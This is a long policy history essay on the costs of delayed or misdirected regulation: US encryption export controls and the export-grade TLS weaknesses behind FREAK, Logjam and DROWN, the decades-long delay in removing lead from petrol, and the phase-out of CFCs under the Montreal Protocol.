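The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, included in its total the sales that technology companies would lose and the savings that other businesses would miss if security worries kept them off cheaper computer networks (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The study's main author described it as the first systematic calculation from outside the technology industry, but neither Gillogly nor McCullagh (1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*) reports who paid for it. McCullagh gives the upper figure as $96 billion and says that key escrow would raise it to $140 billion. That implies nearly $9 billion a year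 for key escrow alone, while the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion.

Even a reliable count of lost sales would overstate the damage to the economy. The workers and money that would have gone into those exports can usually produce something else, so the economy normally loses only a fraction of the value of the sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* cites estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion for this narrower loss from US export controls in general. The institute's figures come to $7 billion to $19 billion a year for encryption alone. The two measures differ because the institute also counted businesses that avoided computer networks, but its upper figure is still hard to believe.

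The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum and expected rapid growth. An estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in actual losses by the mid-1990s therefore seems reasonable, with larger losses later in the decade as people began to shop online. Some of the business went to foreign companies such as Brokat, a German supplier of strong encryption. A student project at Stanford University attributes Brokat's growth to the absence of American competitors. The United States did not lose its lead in software, which had been the larger fear.

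### Weaker security at home

The controls also left Americans with weaker software, although no law required them to use it. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, sold a version with strong encryption in American shops. But foreigners could download the free version, so Netscape limited it to 40-bit keys, and most Americans used that one because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that users could replace, though many would never do so. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls might well have slowed sales of encryption within the United States. This was an advantage for the FBI, which wanted to keep its ability to tap telephones.

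Some of the harm was hard to justify even from the government's point of view. Many sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, which also disabled the identity checks. One multinational had trouble getting permission to encrypt files at an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders later broke in and apparently copied documents and computer files.

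The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit keys easily, and thought such keys would satisfy most businesses for another decade. That was too optimistic, because in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The council had recognised that the permitted length would have to rise over time, but its advice would still have tied exporters to a key length that was about to become insecure.

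### How an old rule caused new weaknesses

Netscape designed SSL, the system that protected web connections, while the export limits were in force. An American server had to communicate with browsers that used strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, so each connection began with a negotiation over which encryption to use. Either side could request a special export mode, as Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains. After the government relaxed the limits, the export modes stayed in SSL's successor, TLS, and in the software on many servers. Removing them took some effort and might have cut off people with old browsers, and they seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

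In March 2015, researchers in France and at Microsoft showed that attackers could exploit export mode. Their attack, called FREAK, requires the attacker to intercept traffic between a browser and a website. When the browser asks for strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to ask for export mode. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which the browser accepts because of a programming error. The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter everything that follows.

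The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that factoring a 512-bit key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing time. Repeating that for every connection would be too slow and expensive, but many servers created one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted. Factoring that one key could therefore expose all of a server's vulnerable visitors. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

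A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It used the export version of Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Because it exploited a flaw in TLS itself, it worked against all modern browsers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on one such prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

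A third team disclosed the DROWN attack in March 2016. It exploited SSLv2, a version of SSL that modern browsers had stopped using but many servers still accepted. The attacker records modern connections, then sends the server thousands of probes in SSLv2's 40-bit export mode. If the server uses the same private key for both protocols, its replies help the attacker decrypt one of the recorded connections. The computing costs about $440.

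Researchers scanned servers across the internet to measure how common the weaknesses were. The figures for FREAK come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who repeated their scans daily.

| Attack | Top million websites | Sites with certificates that browsers trust | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | No figure |
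| DROWN, March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These are shares of servers that were open to attack, and nobody knows how many attacks took place. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser, though several of the most popular browsers were vulnerable. The researchers who found DROWN had no reason to think that anyone had used it before they announced it. The share of trusted sites exposed to FREAK fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent within about a week, largely because a few companies that host many websites changed their settings. By 2019, about 1.2 per cent of servers were still vulnerable to DROWN.

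Programmers and administrators share the blame with the export rules. Programmers made the mistake behind FREAK, and administrators had had 15 years to switch off the export modes. In DROWN's case, administrators had also kept a protocol that experts already considered insecure. But nobody would have built the export modes without the rules, and all three attacks depended on those modes, except for a form of DROWN that needed less computation and used a related programming error. The known damage is mostly the cost of emergency repairs, but undiscovered damage could be larger, since a spy who used one of these attacks before 2015 would have had good reason to keep it secret.

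The controls also encouraged people to distrust the NSA's advice on security. Some suspected a backdoor in widely used elliptic-curve standards, because the agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind them without explanation. The suspicion lasted until October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its model Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

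### What the delay may have been worth

Critics often argue that the controls were futile because anyone abroad could obtain strong encryption. Wolfe made this case in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, published in 1998 by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The paper cited strong foreign ciphers such as IDEA and GOST and argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones. A survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996.

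But the government was trying to delay the spread of encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to many foreign messages. For that purpose, whether ordinary people used foreign products mattered more than whether those products existed. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software. Many of the standalone foreign products were also badly designed. When the National Research Council examined their brochures and manuals, it found a product that accepted a one-character key. The Council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world.

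Every year that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption gave American agencies another year of readable messages, perhaps from terrorists, arms dealers or smaller governments that lacked their own code makers. One intercepted message that prevented an attack might be worth more than a year of lost software sales. Very little about these intercepts is public, so outside accounts of the costs and benefits will tend to understate the benefits.

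The benefit may have been smaller than this suggests. Major powers already used their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect, and the hostile states that mattered most to the NSA were the least likely to respect software licences. Encryption was not widely used inside the United States either, so some foreign traffic would have been unprotected even without the controls. Thirteen of the council's 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the secret details were not essential to the broad policy debate. They still favoured keeping some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies, which suggests that they saw some value in the delay.

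The claims that the controls were futile and that they caused enormous losses are also hard to combine. If foreign customers could easily buy equally good encryption elsewhere, the controls protected no intelligence but could have cost American companies many sales. If customers could not, fewer sales went to foreign competitors, but the controls did delay encryption. The council's evidence from 1996 fits the second case better, though it fits less well for each later year, as foreign companies had more time to catch up.

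### Wrong time or wrong tool?

Encryption does help spies and criminals hide their messages, so the controls were not a regulatory false positive. They were also not obviously premature when they began, because encryption then usually meant specialised machines that customs officers could inspect and that were bought mainly by governments and banks. The National Research Council judged that the controls had worked reasonably well for such hardware.

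The government made the mistake of keeping the controls after encryption had become ordinary software. The rules barely changed between 1992 and 1996, and in that time companies could have released several generations of products. If the government had dropped the 40-bit limit before Netscape designed SSL, the protocol would have had no export mode for the FREAK or DROWN attacks to exploit.

Software would have been hard to contain even with better timing. People abroad could get around the checks on downloads or write their own programs from published research. Green notes that RSA Security, an American company, hired foreign developers because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it. The United States had a better chance of controlling physical goods, as it now tries to do with AI chips. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) urges caution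 about copying the encryption model for AI.

The choice of tool seems to have been the more serious error, especially the decision to permit weakened products. A weakened product can stay in use for decades, and other engineers have to design systems to work with it, whereas a refused licence loses the exporter a sale but has no lasting effect once the government changes its policy. The exemption for banks was safer in this respect because it limited who could buy strong encryption without weakening the encryption itself.

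Even with the 40-bit limit, the government and the software industry could have avoided most of the later trouble by planning to remove the export modes when the rules changed. Some people with old browsers would have lost access to secure websites until they upgraded. But browser makers quickly rejected the short keys after researchers published the attacks in 2015, and they could probably have done the same soon after 2000.

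## What did the delay in removing lead from petrol cost?

American states and cities banned leaded petrol within two years of its launch but soon lifted the bans, and lasting limits came only half a century later. Researchers have since tried to measure the harm in lost IQ points, mental illness, deaths and crimes, and some of their estimates are much more reliable than others.

### What lead did in engines and in people

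In a petrol engine, a piston compresses fuel and air before a spark lights the mixture. Higher compression gives more power, but it makes some fuels ignite too early, which causes the engine to "knock". A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) reports that in December 1921, researchers at General Motors added tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to the fuel in a test engine, and the engine immediately ran more quietly and powerfully. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind the discovery, later invented CFCs. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that avoided the word "lead".

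The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust and food. Doctors measure exposure in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dl). A level of about 100 µg/dl can kill a child. Much lower levels cause no obvious symptoms but reduce children's intelligence and attention, and in adults they are associated with high blood pressure and heart disease. The body stores lead in the bones.

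Researchers have found no safe level of lead in the blood, and the first few micrograms per decilitre seem to do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which children's IQ fell by 7.4 points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dl, but by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30.

### The early bans and how they ended

In October 1922, before sales began, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but a colleague objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would reveal any danger. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about safety, Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found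 this correspondence in government archives. They also found that General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and that the contract eventually let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, approve the results before publication.

In late October 1924, five men died and 35 fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, where 49 people worked with the concentrated lead additive. Some victims hallucinated and became violent. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the death toll across all the plants at 17 or more. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol, and New York kept its ban for more than three years.

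The bans responded to a different hazard from the one that later proved so harmful. The workers had absorbed a concentrated poison, while the public would be exposed to small amounts of lead over many years. The manufacturers could therefore blame the deaths on careless workers and still insist that the public was safe. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines supported them by announcing that its animal tests had found no danger to the public. Scientists at Harvard called the report inadequate, and critics objected that the bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

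The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington in May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation told the attendees that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Alice Hamilton, a leading American expert on lead, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

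Most of the public health specialists thought it unfair to ban the additive without firm proof of harm. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisoning. Few people knew he was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but added that he was "afraid human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

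The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who used ordinary petrol, and with factory workers known to be exposed to lead dust. In January 1926 it reported that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the authorities regulated it properly.

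The study could not have detected the harm that mattered most, because it included no children and the drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, at a time when few cars ran on it. The committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character" and urged Congress to fund further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought the study "half baked".

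Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service recommended a maximum dose of lead, which the Ethyl Corporation readily accepted. But the Service never carried out the follow-up research. The committee's decision was defensible on the evidence it had, since the men showed no clear signs of poisoning and the additive saved fuel. The worse mistake was to treat an interim finding as final. Regular blood tests on children would probably have shown within a decade or two that their lead levels were rising with petrol sales.

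### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

The industry paid for nearly all the research over the next 40 years. Much of it came from a laboratory in Cincinnati run by Robert Kehoe, the dominant expert on lead, who had spoken for the industry at the 1925 conference. General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation gave $130,000 to set up the laboratory.

Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. Critics replied that everyone at the plant was exposed. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too, which he took as confirmation. But the farmers were also contaminated, as Needleman and Gee point out in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, so Kehoe had shown that lead was common but not that it was natural or safe.

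Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while measuring the age of the Earth. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he began to ask where it came from. He compared modern people with ancient mummies and measured lead in dated layers of Greenland ice. In a 1965 paper, he argued that modern bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than preindustrial ones. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

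Patterson had shown that people's lead levels were unnatural, but not that ordinary levels did harm. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, provided much stronger evidence of harm in 1979. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, so he used milk teeth, which store lead for years. He collected them from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had IQs about five points lower and behaved worse in class. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes a 1990 review that Needleman co-wrote, in which twelve later studies gave similar results.

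Needleman is not a neutral historian of the dispute, and the account he wrote with Gee is harsh on his opponents. But *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* agrees that there was no convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposures before 1979. A regulator in the 1950s could truthfully have said that nobody had proved such harm, but hardly anyone without ties to the industry had looked for it.

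### The phase-down

The US government's first effective step was aimed more at smog than at lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and car makers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a separate health rule in 1973, partly because it feared that someone would invent a converter that tolerated lead.

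Manufacturers of the additive sued, arguing that nobody had shown that airborne lead had poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, stating that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". By then the EPA had begun to postpone its limits, which took effect only in October 1979. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing them, but tightened them after objections from doctors, environmentalists and the agency's own staff.

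The EPA then cut the limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986 (Newell and Rogers, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, 2003). Refiners that cut their lead early earned credits they could save or sell to other refiners, which helped small refineries with old equipment. A complete ban followed in 1996.

Children's blood lead fell at the same time. The American average was 13.7 µg/dl in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Part of the fall came about because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans and lead in household paint. But *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) found that blood lead also rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell in winter, and concluded that petrol had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s. *Important steps to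 improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of children in Shanghai with blood lead above 10 µg/dl fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within about a year of the start of the phase-out in 1997.

Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. The trade lasted that long partly because of corruption. In 2010, two former executives of Octel, a British manufacturer of the additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

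### The EPA's sums in 1985

Schwartz and his colleagues at the EPA wrote the agency's official analysis of the cut to 0.1 grams. They used a computer model of American refineries to compare costs under the old and new limits, and estimated that the cut would cost $608 million in 1986. They then added up the benefits for that year.

| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40–59 | 5,897 |
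| Less wear on engines and exhausts | 914 |
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total | 7,821 |

Most of the total depends on the link between lead and blood pressure, which was so new that the EPA did not rely on it. Leaving out the effects on blood pressure, the benefits still exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion. Drivers' savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes were enough by themselves to cover the refiners' costs.

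The analysts deliberately made a low estimate of the benefits to children. They counted $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below a blood lead level of 25 µg/dl. They left out any benefit to children already below that level and any benefit from preventing lasting damage to intelligence. Later research suggests that the benefits they left out were larger than those they counted.

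Waiting for lead to disappear on its own was also a poor plan. Manufacturers of the additive had argued that regulation was unnecessary because old cars would soon be scrapped. But 16 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was usually cheaper. Mainly for this reason, EPA (1985) expected lead use in 1988 to be 67 per cent higher than it had predicted three years earlier.

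### How much harm did leaded petrol do?

The best-known estimate comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood surveys and records of petrol use and population to estimate how much lead each generation had absorbed as children. They then converted those levels into IQ points and concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person.

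The nine-digit total is far more precise than the data allow. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier blood lead levels from petrol sales. The conversion from blood lead to IQ comes from observational studies that followed children. Those studies adjust for income and parents' education, but poor families often lived near busy roads, so the estimates may still include some of the effect of poverty. Paint, pipes and food cans also contributed to the loss, though people often attribute all of it to petrol. If petrol supplied about half the lead, its share of the loss might be closer to 400 million IQ points.

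The same team later applied this method to mental health. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) explains that they again estimated each generation's exposure and converted it into "mental illness points". They attributed about 151 million extra cases of mental disorder to lead. This estimate is weaker than the IQ estimate because far fewer studies have linked childhood lead exposure to later mental illness, and the total assumes that this link is entirely causal.

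Evidence on deaths is scarcer, but one study has a better design. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, was exempt from the ban and used leaded fuel until 2007. In *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (2021), the economists Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik compared counties with racetracks to other counties before and after the switch to unleaded fuel, and found that deaths among elderly people fell near the tracks. Because the switch was sudden and made for reasons unrelated to local health, its effects are much less likely to be confused with those of poverty. But races release a lot of lead in a few days, so the result may not apply to decades of ordinary traffic.

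The most disputed claim is that lead caused much of the violent crime of the late twentieth century. Lead can make children more impulsive, and in the United States crime fell about 20 years after lead in petrol did. In *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (2007), the economist Jessica Wolpaw Reyes compared states where lead had fallen at different times and attributed more than half of the 1990s fall in violent crime to the phase-down.

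That now looks too high. Higney, Hanley and Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies in *The lead-crime hypothesis* (2022) and found that studies reporting a large effect were more likely to be published. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that falling lead levels explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the drop in US homicides. Lead probably increases crime, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to include in an estimate of what the delay cost.

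### Which substitutes were available?

At the 1925 conference, the industry presented tetraethyl lead as the only practical cure for knocking, although its own researchers knew of another. In October 1921, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel's "tremendous advantages". The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives at the conference, but it lasted less than a day and did not cover them.

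Historians disagree about how good alcohol was as an alternative to lead. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, stresses that the industry falsely denied that any alternative existed. About two dozen other countries were already using alcohol blends, and in 1933 the US Navy found that petrol with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. But Midgley expected alcohol made from farm waste to cost two dollars a gallon, several times the price of petrol. In the 1930s an American blend called Agrol sold for the same price as leaded petrol but cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and its factory had closed by 1939. Alcohol would have worked but cost more, at least until producers had more practice.

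Refiners could also raise octane by changing how they processed crude oil, as some American companies were already doing in the 1920s. When the EPA forced the industry to replace lead in the 1980s, process changes supplied about two-thirds of the missing octane, and additives such as MTBE supplied the rest. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This account relies on Needleman's memory of an after-dinner conversation, but the reasoning makes sense for a firm that already had a profitable product.

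### What would acting ten years earlier have saved?

Suppose that the United States had begun its phase-down in 1963 instead of 1973 and then followed the same timetable. Children born in 1963 would have had the lead exposure of those born in 1973, and so on. The total saving would equal the harm that petrol did to children born in the ten years from 1963 to 1972. A rough estimate takes four steps:

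1. About 37 million children were born in the United States in those years.
2. Their average blood lead was at least 13.7 µg/dl, the figure for 1976. It was probably higher, since the phase-down had already begun by then.
3. Petrol supplied half of that, so without it the average would have been about 6.9.
4. With the IQ figures given earlier, a child loses about 7.9 points at 13.7 µg/dl and 5.1 points at 6.9. The difference is 2.8 points.

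Multiplying 37 million children by 2.8 points gives a saving of about 100 million IQ points. If the studies behind the IQ figures overstate the effect twofold, the saving falls to 50 million. It rises to about 200 million if removing lead from petrol caused the entire gain of five to six points that Needleman and Gee report for the fall in blood lead after 1976.

The same source values that full gain at $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births, mostly from higher earnings. A gain of 2.8 points would be worth about half as much, so the total for ten years of births would be between $500 billion and $1.5 trillion in 2000 dollars.

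The EPA's figures for 1988 imply that refiners would pay about 1.6 cents for each gram of lead they replaced. American cars released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the early 1970s. At that rate, replacing all of it for ten years would have cost about $33 billion in 1983 prices, or nearly $60 billion in 2000 prices. Refineries in the 1960s had less advanced equipment, so the actual cost could have been much higher. But even if it had been three times as high and the effect on IQ half as large, the benefits would have been about $250 billion and the cost about $170 billion.

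These sums leave out heart disease, crime and every other country. They are also based on the assumption that such a rule could have passed in 1963, two years before Patterson's paper on lead in the human body and 16 years before Needleman's study of milk teeth. To pass it then, politicians would have needed either the research the 1926 committee had asked for or a willingness to act without it.

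### Waiting for proof

Henderson complained in 1925 that officials would prohibit nothing "until it was proved to have killed a number of people". He wanted manufacturers to prove that a product like tetraethyl lead was harmless before they sold it widely. His rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market, but it would also have blocked many useful products, because nobody can fully prove that something is safe. Officials could instead have allowed limited sales while independent scientists tested for harm.

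Britain and Germany show how much the standard of proof mattered once evidence began to appear. Both governments decided in 1971 to reduce lead in petrol, on scientific advice and with little public pressure. Germany cut the limit to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 by 1976 but postponed that cut, and did not decide on 0.15 until 1981.

British officials kept asking for more certainty. In 1980 a government committee said it could not reach clear conclusions about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. The government later asked the Medical Research Council whether the evidence proved that lead was doing British children obvious harm. The council's first report, in 1984, did not settle the question. A better question would have been whether harm was likely enough to justify the modest cost of removing the lead. Some people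 in AI policy debates now make a similar demand for evidence of harm.

Besides the demand for proof, ministers had another reason to hesitate: Britain had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. The government eventually changed course before the science was settled. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended unleaded petrol for all new cars, and ministers agreed within half an hour of publication. A well-funded public campaign had made lead a political issue, and an election was close. Germany supported the change across Europe largely because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests from air pollution.

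Later research found that Germany's earlier cuts to lead in petrol had an insignificant effect on the economy, although critics had predicted substantial harm. Using a model, German researchers also found that without the limits, average blood lead would have risen well beyond the level that health officials considered dangerous for small children.

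## How late were the limits on CFCs, and what did the delay cost?

Thomas Midgley's team developed the first CFC refrigerant in 1928, but nobody published a warning about CFCs until 1974. In 1987 governments agreed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs, and by 1996 developed countries had almost stopped making them. The European Environment Agency counts CFCs as a case of acting too late. But the treaty is also a leading example of early action, because governments agreed the first cuts before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer.

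### The uses of CFCs

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs, which consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, don't burn and are barely toxic. A ban in the 1930s would have done harm by keeping more dangerous gases in people's kitchens. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used CFCs to propel sprays from cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam, cool cars and clean circuit boards. Related compounds called halons, which contain bromine, were used to put out fires.

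In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched everything industry had released, so nothing near the ground seemed to be removing it. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that the gas posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would eventually go.

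### How chlorine destroys ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms instead of the usual two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, the layer of air between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light. CIRES's *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026) lists eye damage, skin cancer and smaller harvests among the effects of letting that light through. CFCs destroy ozone in four steps:

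1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so over several years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl).
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a lone oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

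The last two steps then repeat. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate. At any moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in these compounds, which do not destroy ozone.

The process runs much faster over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Lone oxygen atoms are scarce there, but pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules can join and then break apart in sunlight, which frees the chlorine by another route. Within weeks, most of the ozone in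 the lower stratosphere is gone, which nobody predicted before 1985.

### The ban on spray cans

Molina and Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in *Nature* in June 1974. They calculated that CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. If that was right, ozone loss would continue for decades after production stopped, and by the time anyone could measure a loss, much of the damage would be unavoidable. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. A National Academy of Sciences committee largely supported the theory in 1976.

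Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheaper propellants such as butane, though butane catches fire easily. Many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. In 1978 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

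The American ban came only four years after the first warning, before anyone had detected ozone loss. According to CIRES, early ground measurements showed natural variation but no clear sign of depletion. The ban cost little and stopped a large source of a gas that stays in the air for decades, though critics could have called it premature on the evidence available in 1978.

### The stalled years

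Most other governments did much less. The European Community agreed in 1980 to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent from its 1976 level and to cap its capacity to produce the main CFCs. The cap had little effect, because European factories were running well below capacity. World production of the two main CFCs had peaked in 1974 and then fallen, but by 1983 it was growing again as refrigeration, foam and electronics used more of them.

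In October 1980 the EPA proposed to limit total American production of CFCs, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes at about the same time. The obvious substitutes cost more to make than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them unless a rule required it.

The science also seemed to support waiting, because the predicted damage kept shrinking. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16.5 per cent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, mainly because chemists had measured the relevant reaction rates more accurately.

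The estimated risk from recombinant DNA had also fallen in the late 1970s, but Rowe and Martin had tested that danger directly. The ozone estimates came from models that all left out the reactions on cloud particles, and measuring the other reactions more precisely could not reveal that omission.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply every spring. The October average there had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. One hundred units of ozone would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but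 the software that processed the data had flagged them as probable errors.

Scientists proposed three main explanations for the ozone hole: chlorine, a change in the winds that brought in air with little ozone, and nitrogen compounds linked to the sun's activity. To test them, NASA sent aircraft into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987. Measurements from the flights showed that ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

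On 16 September 1987, while the flights were still under way, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators had based their case on the older theory of slow global ozone loss and set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The hole probably influenced them anyway, since it had shown that the ozone layer could change far more quickly than any model predicted.

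The first version of the Montreal Protocol was a compromise between the United States, which had sought cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which had preferred a freeze. Countries agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent, which would only have slowed their build-up in the atmosphere. CFCs last so long that holding their concentration steady would have required a cut of about 85 per cent. Countries tightened the limits twice in the next five years.

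| Agreement | CFC limits for developed countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, then a 50% cut by 1998 | Freeze on halons from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Limits on two chlorine solvents; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Halon phase-out by 1994; limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |

The treaty made this easy in two ways. It required expert panels to review the science, the technology and the economics at least every four years. It also let the parties speed up cuts to any listed substance through an "adjustment", which they could pass by a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus. An adjustment binds every party after six months without ratification. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The first review drew on strong new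 evidence. In March 1988 an international panel had reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Late by one measure, early by another

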